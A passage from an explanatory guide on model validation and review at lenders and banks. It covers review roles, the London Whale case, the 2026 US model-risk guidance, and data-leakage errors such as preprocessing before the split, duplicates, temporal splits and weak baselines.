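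The builders should see the draft review before the committee does. The Institute for Replication sends its reports to the original authors before publishing them, and about 95% of the authors respond. Around two-thirds of the reviewers said the exchange had improved their report, often because the authors explained a variable or supplied missing data. Some disagreement remained for 23% of papers. A committee can handle such disagreement if the finding sets out both positions.

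The reviewer also has to check the builders' corrections, since a correction can introduce a new error. The procedure in *When AI Analysts Disagree* requires a new audit of every fix and doesn't let an analysis proceed until every serious finding is resolved. At the lender, the reviewer would re-run the comparison on the corrected version and record the new default rate beside the old one.

### What published procedures include

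Teams that publish their review procedures generally cover only part of this sequence.

| Procedure | Reviewers and time | What they examine | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | At least one; about an hour | Code, which they also run; sample cases; other data or methods | Required approval, money, written follow-up |
| Cash App | Two; reading plus a 30-minute meeting | Code and automatic records of data, settings and results | Re-running, rebuilding, money |
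| BBVA AI Factory | At least two; a checkpoint in each of five phases | Idea, data, solution, validation, monitoring | Re-running, rebuilding |
| Palachy | One; two meetings of at least an hour | The builder's presentation, against a checklist | Re-running, rebuilding |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Authors or journal referees; no set time | 32 items that a paper should report | Money, slices, monitoring |

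Square is the only one of the three companies that tells reviewers to run the code and check the result against other data or methods. Its reviewers can also question the business reasoning. The builder names a reviewer when the work starts and later hands over the code, the documents and a few cases checked by hand. Before the review is done, the builder may show managers the results with a warning. An hour is enough to run a query and look at some customers, but usually not to reconstruct the result. The Institute for Replication's teams spent an average of 13 working days on each paper.

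BBVA AI Factory starts its reviews before anyone builds a model, so reviewers can object to a bad target early. A senior data scientist leads the review team, which meets the builders at the end of each of the first four phases. They meet again at the start of the fifth phase, monitoring, before the model goes live. After a favourable review, the participants write a one-page record of the phase. When BBVA described this process, it was still planning its guidelines for detecting bias.

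Palachy also reviews a project twice, once when the data scientist has chosen an approach and once when the model is ready. At each meeting, the data scientist presents the work and the reviewer goes through the checklist, then approves or rejects the work. The second checklist, by Philip Tannor, has nine headings, including leakage, overfitting and "stupid bugs". But a reviewer who sees just a presentation will find a stupid bug only if it has visibly affected the results.

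Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 19 researchers, agreed on the most detailed list of questions, which has 32 items in eight groups. They published it as *REFORMS* in *Science Advances* in 2024. In the *REFORMS checklist template*, they ask authors to justify each input, explain how they tuned the baseline and give an uncertainty estimate for every performance figure. A lender could use most of this unchanged, although the researchers exclude commercial prediction from the checklist's scope. They argue that a company has often already decided to use some model and only has to choose the best, and that it can easily see whether the predictions come true. Both points hold for a website that predicts millions of clicks a day, but not for the lender, which hasn't decided to buy the ensemble and would wait months or years to learn who defaults.

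Palachy Affek (2021), *Postmortem*, describes how the checklist had worked at client companies a year after Palachy Affek proposed it. Reviews were easy to skip because nothing blocked an unreviewed data science project, whereas software teams can set their tools to block any code change that a colleague hasn't approved. The person under review had to notice when a review was due, arrange the meeting and volunteer for criticism. Reviewers rarely found time to prepare. Meetings meant for finding weaknesses often turned into brainstorming about new models, perhaps because technical suggestions feel less personal than criticism of someone's planning.

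The reviews produced useful feedback, and much of the benefit came from preparing for them, which made data scientists think harder about the risks in their own projects. Palachy Affek now advises putting the review in the calendar on the project's first day and agreeing on three or four issues to focus on. For the lender, those might be the definition of default, the fairness of the baseline and the loss per default. Cash App goes further and requires a review before any new model goes live. Its reviewers rarely ask for changes, which could mean that the models are good or that the reviews are not thorough enough to find problems.

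## Who reviews, and what authority the reviewer needs

A reviewer's finding changes nothing unless someone with power over the project acts on it. American bank regulators therefore want "effective challenge", which requires reviewers with expertise, independence and influence. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, reviewers challenge the model from its development through its monitoring in use.

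### Expertise, independence and standing

Suppose the lender's ensemble relies on a field that staff fill in only after a borrower has missed a payment. This is data leakage, and it makes the 3.4% default rate worthless. An experienced loan officer who has never trained a model might miss the leak and approve the report because 3.4% looks plausible. A data scientist whose bonus depends on the launch might notice the field but accept the builders' assurance that it hardly matters. A junior analyst from another team might report the leak to the head of lending, who has already announced the launch date and goes ahead with the launch anyway.

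The loan officer lacks expertise, the data scientist lacks independence, and the analyst lacks authority. The first two produce reviews with no serious findings, which the credit committee cannot tell from good reviews of sound work, while the analyst at least leaves a record.

The earlier formula for the value of a review, p × d × L − C, can take account of all three. Expertise raises the detection rate, d. Let r be the share of detected errors that the reviewer reports frankly, and a the share of reported errors on which managers act. Then

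value = p × d × r × a × L − C

The earlier example, in which a review was worth up to £60,000, assumed that r and a were both 1. If d, r and a all fall by half, the review is worth £7,500. A strong reviewer can't make up for managers who rarely act on the findings. If they act on only a tenth of them, the original review is worth £6,000. Doubling the detection rate would raise that to £12,000, while persuading managers to act on half of the findings instead would raise it to £30,000.

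Independent reviewers often know less about a model, because the people who know it best are usually the ones who built it. Independence is also a matter of degree, since a colleague on a neighbouring team may report to the same manager as the builders, and an outside consultant may hope for another contract. The Federal Reserve asks only for "sufficient" independence and lets each bank decide how much that is.

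### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had risk managers, a risk committee and internal model reviewers in 2012, when it lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The trades became known as the whale trades because they were so large. A Senate subcommittee investigated, and its chair described the findings to bank regulators in a letter, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

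The Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits, and its London traders ran the derivatives portfolio. In late 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a figure that helps determine how much capital a bank must hold. The traders estimated that selling enough positions would cost between $400 million and $516 million. The head of the office asked whether they could avoid a "fire sale", and the traders bought new positions that were supposed to offset the old ones. Between January and March 2012 the portfolio grew from about $51 billion to about $157 billion.

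The office measured its daily risk with a Value at Risk (VaR) model, which estimates how much a portfolio might lose in one day in ordinary markets. If the 95% VaR is $100 million, the office should lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty. Early in 2012 the office had a new VaR model that understated the risk. CFO magazine, which summarised the bank's own inquiry, reported that a risk committee had approved the model. An internal group that reviewed it found that staff calculated VaR on spreadsheets and that the process was "error prone". The bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculation. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), drawing on the same inquiry, reported that an error in one formula lowered the VaR.

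The reviewers had recognised the kind of weakness that mattered, but the bank kept relying on the spreadsheet. If a second person had rebuilt the calculation from its written description, they would have had a good chance of finding the faulty formula, because the two versions would have given different figures.

The people best placed to object would have found it hard to do so. *CFO* reports that the office's risk committee met infrequently and that some risk managers didn't consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office's practices. The office's new chief risk officer took over in early 2012 and was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions.

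A separate team, the bank's Quantitative Research office, produced a much clearer warning. Its model estimated how much a portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress, at a 99% confidence level. By the end of February, the estimate for the Chief Investment Office had more than quadrupled in less than seven weeks, to $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager in the investment office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The head of Quantitative Research defended it, explaining that the traders had added $33 billion of new derivatives in those weeks, but trading continued until 23 March.

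The risk manager later testified that the $6.3 billion had turned out to be accurate. That slightly overstates the evidence for the model, because a single outcome can't confirm an estimate of the worst year in a hundred, especially when the losses came in fairly calm credit markets. But a fourfold rise in the estimate in seven weeks called for an explanation before anyone bought more, and the bank had an explanation. The subcommittee's chair argued that heeding the warning would have prevented the very large trades in the second half of March. Quantitative Research had the expertise and sat outside the investment office, but the trading continued despite its warning.

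### Separate people for separate jobs

Banks commonly divide the work among developers, validators and internal auditors. The Federal Reserve warns about conflicts of interest between these groups, such as when developers and validators answer to managers with different incentives. If the lender's validators reported to the head of lending, whose pay rises when the lender makes more loans, they would have a reason to be lenient with a model that approves more people. They could report to the chief risk officer instead.

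A bank that buys its model should still learn how the model works, have someone validate it and compare its predictions with what happens, even though the seller may refuse to hand over the code or the training data. The Federal Reserve also advises banks to record each recommendation, the response to it and any exception that managers allowed. An auditor can use these records to see how often managers overrule the validators.

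British civil servants work with four roles, which the Government Analysis Function defines in the *AQuA Book*. The lender could fill them like this.

| Role | At the lender | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Head of lending | Sets the question, agrees the approach and accepts the work as fit for purpose |
| Analyst | Lead data scientist | Designs and carries out the work, tests it and acts on the assurer's findings |
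| Assurer | Data scientist from another team | Reviews the analyst's tests, adds others, reports errors and confirms to the approver that the work is sound |
| Approver | Chief risk officer | Scrutinises the work of analyst and assurer and confirms that the checking was adequate |

A team or committee can fill a role, but one person must be accountable for it. The analyst and the assurer must always be different people, although the commissioner may also be the approver on a quick or simple job. The person working to a deadline then also decides whether the checking was thorough enough, so the lender would do well to separate those two roles when a lot of money is at stake.

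Under this scheme, the assurer can't veto a project but can withhold confirmation from the approver. This gives the assurer modest authority, which depends on the approver's willingness to delay. The Government Analysis Function asks senior leaders to support that authority by making sure people at any level can raise concerns about quality, and by counting reviews of colleagues' work as part of an analyst's job.

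Independent reviewers are harder to find in a small team than in a large one. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, has a small team that reviews analysis from across the department, including a sample of its most important models. Other departments can exchange reviewers or pay the Government Actuary's Department, a university or a contractor to do the review. The energy department trains its reviewers partly on a model containing deliberate errors.

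Formal roles don't guarantee that anyone will find an error. The Department for Education miscalculated schools' funding allocations for 2024–25, and its quality assurance failed to detect the mistake. The department then investigated the cause and published an independent external review.

### Matching the effort to the risk

No organisation can fully validate every calculation. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to weigh how likely an error is against how much harm it would do. The harm depends on the decision, so analysts can rarely change it, and most extra checking works by making errors less likely.

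An analysis needs more checking if it uses a new method, has a large effect on the public, will be in use for a long time, or is the only basis for a decision. If a model is reused for a new purpose, reviewers need to check again whether the old method and assumptions still fit. Nobody did this for the West Coast rail model. The lender's ensemble meets nearly all of these conditions. The scorecard's monthly re-run meets few of them, so a reviewer can concentrate on whether staff used the right version and data.

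If the risk is still high after the planned checks, the guide says the organisation should add more checks, drop the work or pass the risk to someone else. If the work has to go ahead anyway, the commissioner should fully understand the risk. Medium risk needs the commissioner's agreement, and low risk is acceptable. When time is short, the analyst should deal with the largest risks first and tell the commissioner which ones remain. Stronger measures add to the basic ones, so a lender that hires an outside reviewer should still have its data scientists test their own code.

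American regulators use a similar scale with different terms. A model's "inherent risk" comes from its complexity, assumptions and data, and its "materiality" from its purpose and how much business depends on it. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list the model, watch its performance and note what would make it more important.

Suppose the ensemble's default rate in use is 5%, compared with 4% for the scorecard. If the lender uses the ensemble for all 10,000 loans, it has 100 extra defaults and loses £600,000. If it first tries the ensemble on only 500 loans, it has 5 extra defaults and loses £30,000, so a lighter review is reasonable. But the difference between 25 defaults and the scorecard's 20 could easily be chance, so the trial won't show whether the model works, and the lender should complete the full review before expanding it.

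The Federal Reserve also wants banks to look at the risk from all their models together. If the lender's credit, pricing and fraud models all use the same income data, an error in that data would affect all three, even if each model had passed its own review.

### The American guidance of April 2026

SR 11-7 was the main American reference for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the guidance described above. The OCC announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin in which it also withdrew its handbook on model risk and its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

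The lender's scorecard and ensemble would both count as models under SR 26-2. The calculation that turns 60 avoided defaults into a £210,000 saving would not, because it is simple arithmetic, yet a mistake in it could reverse the decision. A method in a spreadsheet can still count as a model, as JPMorgan's VaR calculation would, because it rested on statistical theory.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also matter to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance didn't require them to validate their models every year.

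SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow it. According to a footnote, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe or unsound practices. They would not criticise a bank just for having no validation unit, but they could act if its untested models put the bank in danger.

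The agencies accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model before its validation is complete. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limits, tell the people affected about them, and add controls such as a cap on its use. At the lender, this could mean using the ensemble for only 5% of applications until the validators finish. A weakness of this exception is that the managers who want the model are usually the ones who judge whether the need is urgent.

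The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends on the review's rigour and effectiveness rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. JPMorgan's experience partly supports this, since the bank had the right functions on its organisation chart and the review still failed. But its risk managers doubted their own independence, and reporting lines strongly affect independence. Structure is also easier for an outsider to check than rigour, because an examiner can find out in minutes who a validator reports to but has to read the validator's work to judge how searching it was.

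### The argument over lighter rules

In a submission to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, agreed that the principles of model risk management should apply to banks' use of AI. But it complained that supervisors interpreted and applied the old guidance inconsistently, so banks couldn't tell what the rules required. The law firm Davis Polk describes the 2026 version as more "principles-based", meaning that it states aims and lets each bank choose how to meet them.

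A bank with three data scientists can't staff a separate validation department, and a rule that required one might produce one in name only. The bank could do better by paying an outside expert to spend two weeks asking hard questions about its one important model. Detailed rules can also draw effort towards documents that satisfy an examiner and away from the models most likely to fail.

The main argument against the agencies' promise not to criticise non-compliance is that it leaves validators with less authority. A validator who wants to delay a profitable model has to persuade managers. When supervisors enforce the rules, the validator can warn that an examiner will object. The promise weakens that warning, so the validator depends more on the goodwill of the managers under challenge. After the London Whale losses, the Senate subcommittee's chair drew the opposite lesson from the agencies'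 in 2026, and urged regulators in a letter to limit banks' discretion over their risk and capital models, partly because some models had been manipulated to understate risk.

The footnote about unsafe or unsound practices leaves supervisors some power, but they have since narrowed their focus on those practices too. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced a final rule, issued with the FDIC, on such practices and on "matters requiring attention", its formal criticisms of banks. It said its wider aim was to direct attention to the most significant risks and make enforcement more predictable. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for criticising banks, warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

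SR 26-2 is less than eight months old, and bad loans can take years to appear, so neither side has results to support its view yet. The case for lighter rules is strongest for banks whose managers already listen to their validators. The lighter rules have taken some outside support away from validators, who need it most at banks whose managers don't listen.

### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which acts on its own. The agencies tell banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for these systems. The guidance would not cover an AI agent that read applications, requested missing documents and approved loans, although such an agent could do more damage than the lender's tree ensemble.

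American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the hardest problems themselves. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, adds that banks remain responsible for these risks with or without detailed guidance. Others see less of a gap. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on their existing risk frameworks to guide their use of AI (Quartz, 2026).

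In April the agencies said they would soon issue a public request for information about banks' use of AI. It was still planned in June, and they don't appear to have issued it by early December. Meanwhile, Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. The same month, state attorneys general asked Congress to reverse the federal agencies' direction on agentic AI, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

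The OCC then filled part of the gap for its own examiners with a framework, which it announced on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title is the US administration's new name for AI. The OCC says that the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and that AI helped write the text, which a person reviewed and approved. Examiners may rank a system by the harm it could do and its power to act, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple rule-based agent that can move money may therefore deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

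A lender that uses an AI agent to approve loans could have a person confirm each decision before it takes effect, or have someone monitor the agent with the power to stop it. Confirming each decision is safer if the person actually examines every case, but it removes much of the saving from automation. With monitoring, some bad loans may go out before anyone steps in.

The OCC's framework is no more binding than SR 26-2. It sets no expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework also allows the independence of model risk work to vary with the possible consequences, how quickly the system changes and how much the bank depends on outside suppliers. British government guidance is firmer on both points, though it applies to public bodies, not banks.

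| | SR 26-2 | OCC framework | *AQuA Book* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | OCC bank examiners | British government analysts |
| Force | No enforceable standards | No enforceable standards | Some rules mandatory, others "comply or explain" |
| Generative and agentic AI | Left out | Main subject | AI included |
| Independence of the reviewer | Enough to stay objective | May vary with the use | Analyst and assurer always different people |

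## Errors that make a model look better than it is

Suppose the invented lender's ensemble has an input called "contact count". It counts calls from the collections department to borrowers who have stopped paying, but the builders assumed that it counts an applicant's calls to the lender. They extracted their data after the test loans had ended, so the file includes those collections calls, which a new applicant has never received.

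If every branch logged its calls in this field, the ensemble would avoid nearly all defaults on the test set, and anyone would be suspicious. If only one branch did, the field would reveal about one defaulter in eight, and the result would be a believable 3.4%.

When the reviewer removes the input and retrains the ensemble, the default rate on the test set rises to 3.9%. The lender would avoid 10 defaults a year instead of 60. That would save £60,000, but the system costs £150,000 to run, so the project would lose £90,000 a year. The confidence interval from the earlier comparison, 0.3 to 0.9 points, accounts for chance in which loans ended up in the test set, but not for the contamination in the file they all came from. The original ensemble's default rate might be even higher than 3.9% in use, because it relies on a field that is zero for every new applicant.

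The public loan records of LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lending platform that researchers often study, contain fields like this. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) removes several of them as leaks, including late fees received, the date of the last payment, and collection fees charged after the loan was written off. It also removes the grade that LendingClub gave each loan. *The Challenger* (2025) also excludes information from after the loan was issued, but it keeps the grade. Either choice can be right, because an investor choosing among listed loans can see the grade, but LendingClub can't use it as an input before assigning it. The reviewer therefore has to know who will use the model and when.

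One warning sign of a leak is a single input that matters far more than the rest. A partial leak may not stand out, so it is safer to check when each input was recorded and whether anyone changes it later. The reviewer can also compare the inputs for a few test applicants with a backup from the day each applied.

### Eight types of leakage

The collection calls are an example of data leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that arises from data collection, sampling or preparation. It divides leakage into eight types, shown here with invented examples about the lender.

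| Type of leakage | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| No test set | The builders measure the default rate on the loans they used for training |
| Preprocessing training and test data together | They fill in missing incomes using all the loans |
| Selecting inputs on training and test data together | They keep the 30 inputs that best separate good loans from bad in the whole file |
| Duplicates | A change of computer system stored some loans twice |
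| Illegitimate inputs | The ensemble uses collection calls |
| Temporal leakage | The builders train on 2025 loans and test on 2024 loans |
| Dependence between training and test cases | The same borrower has a loan in each |
| Sampling bias in the test set | The test set leaves out applications from brokers |

Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage, though earlier writers had not. They include it because, like other leakage, it gives a model a higher score than it would get on the population the claim is about.

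### Preprocessing before the split

Builders usually prepare their data before training, for example by filling gaps and rescaling numbers. If they do this before setting the test cases aside, information about those cases can reach the model. The harm depends on the step. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, tested ten kinds of model on a public dataset of 7,043 customers of a fictional telephone company, about 27% of whom left. Rescaling the inputs before the split made no difference. Oversampling before the split raised the average F1 score from 0.58 to 0.84. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged customers who really leave, with recall, the share of leavers whom the model flags:

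F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Oversampling is a remedy for rare outcomes. SMOTE, the method Roy tested, creates artificial leavers at random points between a real leaver and a similar one. If the builder oversamples before splitting the data, a real leaver can land in the test set while an artificial near-copy lands in the training set. In Roy's leaky version, about 36% of the artificial training cases were near-copies of test cases.

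Roy attributes the jump in F1 to the way SMOTE constructs these cases. Some of it probably occurs simply because oversampling first also makes half of the test cases leavers. Even without any copying, a model that finds 80% of leavers and wrongly flags 27% of the others has an F1 of 0.63 when 27% of customers leave and 0.77 when half do. Roy's scores for logistic regression were almost the same, at 0.63 and 0.78. The tree ensembles gained 23 to 30 points, so near-copies probably helped them more.

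Research on card fraud contains the same mistake. Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, criticise 20 published approaches to the problem, several of which balanced the data before splitting it. They then made the mistake deliberately with a very simple neural network with no hidden layer. It appeared to find 94% of frauds with a precision of 97.6%. They didn't run a clean version for comparison, so their experiment can't show how much of this performance came from the leak.

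Using test data to select a model's inputs can also inflate its score. Among 1,000 measurements unrelated to whether patients recover, about 50 will seem to separate those who recovered from those who didn't at the usual 5% threshold. If the test patients' data was used to pick those 50, a model that uses them will seem to work on those patients. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, measured this effect using brainwave recordings from three groups of people with and without schizophrenia. When they narrowed hundreds of inputs to ten, including test data in the selection raised accuracy by about 9 points on average. When they kept half of the inputs, the effect was negligible.

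A reviewer can look for these mistakes by reading the code from the top and noting every step before the split. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that flags some of them. To measure their effect, the reviewer moves the split to the start, repeats the preparation using only the training data, and compares the scores.

### Duplicates and repeated customers

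A model can do well on a test case because its training data included a copy of it. Exact copies are easy to find and sometimes too few to matter. Roy found only 22 among the 7,043 telephone customers. Near-copies are harder to find. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a comparison of models that classify brain tumours from scans, corrects its authors' earlier estimate that leakage had added less than half a point to accuracy. Their first search for copied images was incomplete, and a fuller one raised the estimate to 3 to 8 points.

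The first estimate had a second fault. It compared test images that had copies in the training data with test images that didn't, but the two groups came from different sources. The new estimate came from retraining the models on a clean split and measuring the change in score on the same images. In one set of tests, accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points on images that had a copy in the original training data, and by 2 to 7 points on images that shared only a patient with it. On average, accuracy hardly changed on images that shared neither.

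Splitting different records of one person between training and test data can inflate accuracy as much as having copies in both. Racz and Csukly cut each brainwave recording into ten-second pieces and trained tree ensembles to recognise schizophrenia. On a dataset of 28 people, accuracy was 97% when the pieces were split at random, but 65% when each person's pieces stayed on one side of the split. Guessing would give 50%. The ensemble had partly learned to recognise individuals. A more advanced recent model, which other researchers had trained on a huge collection of recordings, had the same problem, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 73% on the same data. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* cites a similar comparison on brain scans, in which accuracy dropped from 94% to 66%.

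The same problem arises when a business stores a row per customer per month, or when one borrower takes out several loans. If a file has more rows than customers, the reviewer should split the data by customer, retrain the model and compare the results. Searching for rows that match on everything except the account number will also find some customers who have two accounts.

### Random splits of time-ordered data

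Suppose a large employer closed in April and many of its workers stopped repaying their loans. If the lender splits its loans at random into training and test sets, the training data include some of those workers, and the model learns to give lower scores to similar workers in the test set. In real use, the lender would have made its April decisions before knowing about any of those defaults.

The choice of split can change which model appears best. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) assembled eight datasets from industrial uses such as loan default and delivery times, and compared random splits with splits by date. The ranking of methods changed, and the lead of XGBoost, a popular tree-ensemble method, shrank. They also examined 100 datasets that researchers commonly use to compare such methods. Changes over time could affect 53 of them, but only 15 had the dates needed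 to split by time.

Besides putting the later loans in the test set, the lender should train only on loans whose outcomes were known by the first day of the test period. If a loan counts as bad only after 90 days without payment, the lender can't yet know the outcome of a loan it made last month.

In *Beyond Churn*, Chopra, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the Royal Bank of Canada followed most of this advice when predicting whether a client would move money to another institution within 90 days. They trained the model on January to March 2025, left out April to June, and evaluated it on July to September. The gap meant the training outcomes were complete before the evaluation began. But they split the July-to-September records at random, using one half to choose settings and the other as the test set. Unless they kept each client's records together, a client's July record could influence the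 settings and the same client's August record could be in the test set. The team acknowledges that the two halves are not in date order.

### A test population unlike the one in use

Even a clean split gives a misleading score if the test cases differ from those the organisation will meet. Fraud detection is a clear example because fraud is rare. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) reports tests on an original set of 123 frauds and 71,079 legitimate transactions, and on an artificially balanced set with 71,079 of each. Results on the balanced set looked close to ideal. If a model catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate transactions, about 99% of its flags on the balanced set are correct. On the original set, it flags about 111 frauds and 711 legitimate transactions, so fewer than 14% of its flags are correct. A bank that used the balanced result to decide how many investigators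 to hire would hire far too few.

A model's score can also depend on where the data were collected. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes a competition to detect autism from brain scans, in which the organisers kept the test data private. The best entries reached an AUC of about 0.80 on the private data, but only 0.72 on scans from an outside site. Removing hard cases can also make a model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

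The reviewer can compare the test set with last month's real cases, starting with the share of bad outcomes and then the mix of regions, products and sales channels. If the mix differs but every group is well represented in the test set, the reviewer can weight the groups to match. Weighting can't correct for people missing from the test set, such as applicants a lender has always refused, or for changes after launch.

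### The civil-war papers and weak baselines

Kapoor and Narayanan's case study shows how several of these errors can mislead a whole line of research. Some political scientists had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression at predicting civil wars. Kapoor and Narayanan narrowed 124 papers to the 12 that predicted civil war, used a test set, and shared all their code and data. They found errors in four, the same four that claimed complex models were better. All four had appeared in leading journals.

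The papers were by Muchlinski and colleagues, Colaresi and Mahmood, Wang, and Kaufman and colleagues. The first three rows of this table show AUC and the last shows accuracy, each for the best model of its kind.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
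| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 99.0% | 97.4% | 97.2% |

Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values for the training and test data together. More than 95% of the values in their test set were missing, and the tool they used to fill them in had access to the outcomes. It therefore gave peaceful countries one set of invented values and countries at war another. For agricultural exports, the peaceful countries' values fell within a narrow band. A random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, can pick out such a band, but logistic regression can't because its predicted risk can only steadily rise or steadily fall as an input increases. Two later papers, one by Colaresi and Mahmood and one by Wang, reused a dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in.

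In this case, leakage made the comparison with the baseline unfair even though both models used the same data, because the complex model could make fuller use of the leak. The error was also hard to find. Kapoor and Narayanan report that two published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues' paper missed it, and that the code revised in response still contained it.

Kaufman and colleagues' paper contained a different leak. Their inputs included other researchers' counts of civil wars in progress, which nearly reveal the outcome being predicted. They also compared their models with a weak baseline, a rule that always predicts peace and is right 86.1% of the time. A rule that predicts the same outcome as the year before is right 97.5% of the time, and after correction none of the models beat it.

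These results concern small datasets about rare events, so they don't show that complex models are useless elsewhere. They suggest that, before comparing two models, the reviewer should run a quick test of the simplest rule an experienced employee would use, such as refusing anyone who missed a payment last year. A baseline that does worse than such a rule makes any new model look good, just as an outdated scorecard does.

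### Metrics that do not match the decision

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is a poor measure of a model's performance when one outcome is rare. Chopra and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.1% but explain that this is mostly because nearly 95% of the test cases are negative, so a model that predicted nobody would move money would be right almost 95% of the time. More usefully, they report that the model finds 75% of the clients who move money and that 86% of its flags are correct. Hayat and Magnier criticise a fraud paper that reports an accuracy of about 97% on data where calling every transaction honest would be 99.8% accurate.

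F1 is better for rare outcomes, but it doesn't account for money. Roy calculated what the telephone company would lose at different cut-offs, assuming that flagging a customer costs $50, the price of an offer to stay, and that missing a customer who leaves costs 24 months of that customer's bills. The last row of the table applies the same assumptions to a company that uses no model.

| Who gets an offer | F1 | Cost for 1,409 customers |
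|---|---|---|
| Risk of leaving at least 50% (the usual default) | 0.57 | $311,496 |
| Risk at least 38% (highest F1) | 0.63 | $213,283 |
| Risk at least 4% (lowest cost) | 0.52 | $59,300 |
| Everyone | 0.42 | $70,450 |

The cheapest of the three cut-offs has the lowest F1. It saves about $154,000 compared with the cut-off that maximises F1, but most of that saving comes from sending more offers. Sending everyone an offer would cost only about $11,000 more than using the model, and a manager deciding whether to buy the model needs that figure.

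Roy's calculation also assumes that every offer succeeds. An offer is worth making when

risk of leaving × chance that the offer works × value of the customer > cost of the offer

On Roy's figures, a customer who leaves is worth about $1,600. If every offer works, the company should make one to any customer whose risk of leaving exceeds about 3%. If only one in five works, the threshold rises to about 16%, and far fewer customers should get an offer. The reviewer should ask what the organisation will do with each prediction, put a price on each kind of error, and compare the model with treating everyone the same.

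### Picking the best of fifty models

A test set can mislead even if it contains no leaks and matches the real population. Suppose a team builds 50 models, all of which would be right 80% of the time in the long run, and tests each on the same 2,000 cases. The standard error of each score is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.009

or 0.9 percentage points. Some models will score above 80% by luck and others below. If their errors are independent, the highest of 50 scores will on average be about 2.25 standard errors above the true value. The best model will therefore appear to be right about 82% of the time, 2 points too many.

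| Equally good models tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 2.5 points |

When a team picks the model with the best test score, that score tends to overstate the model's performance. The excess is smaller when the models make the same mistakes, as models trained on the same data tend to do. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so with a correlation of 0.75, the best of 50 models would look 1 point too good instead of 2. Testing on four times as many cases would also halve the excess.

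Truong and colleagues call this repeated use of one test set "multi-test leakage". A winning model is especially suspect if the record of runs shows many attempts and its lead over the other models is no more than one or two standard errors. In the example, the winner's score would probably fall back to about 80% in a single test on fresh cases. Chopra and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings, chose between them on one half of their evaluation data, and got the same score to three decimal places on the other half. Each half had about 150,000 records, so chance had little effect on the scores.

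If a company judges every new model on the same test set for five years and always keeps the best one, the recorded scores may improve even if the models don't.

### How common these errors are

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 the list on their project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The share of papers with errors ranged from 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their total as a lower bound, because most reviewers had read the papers without checking the code.

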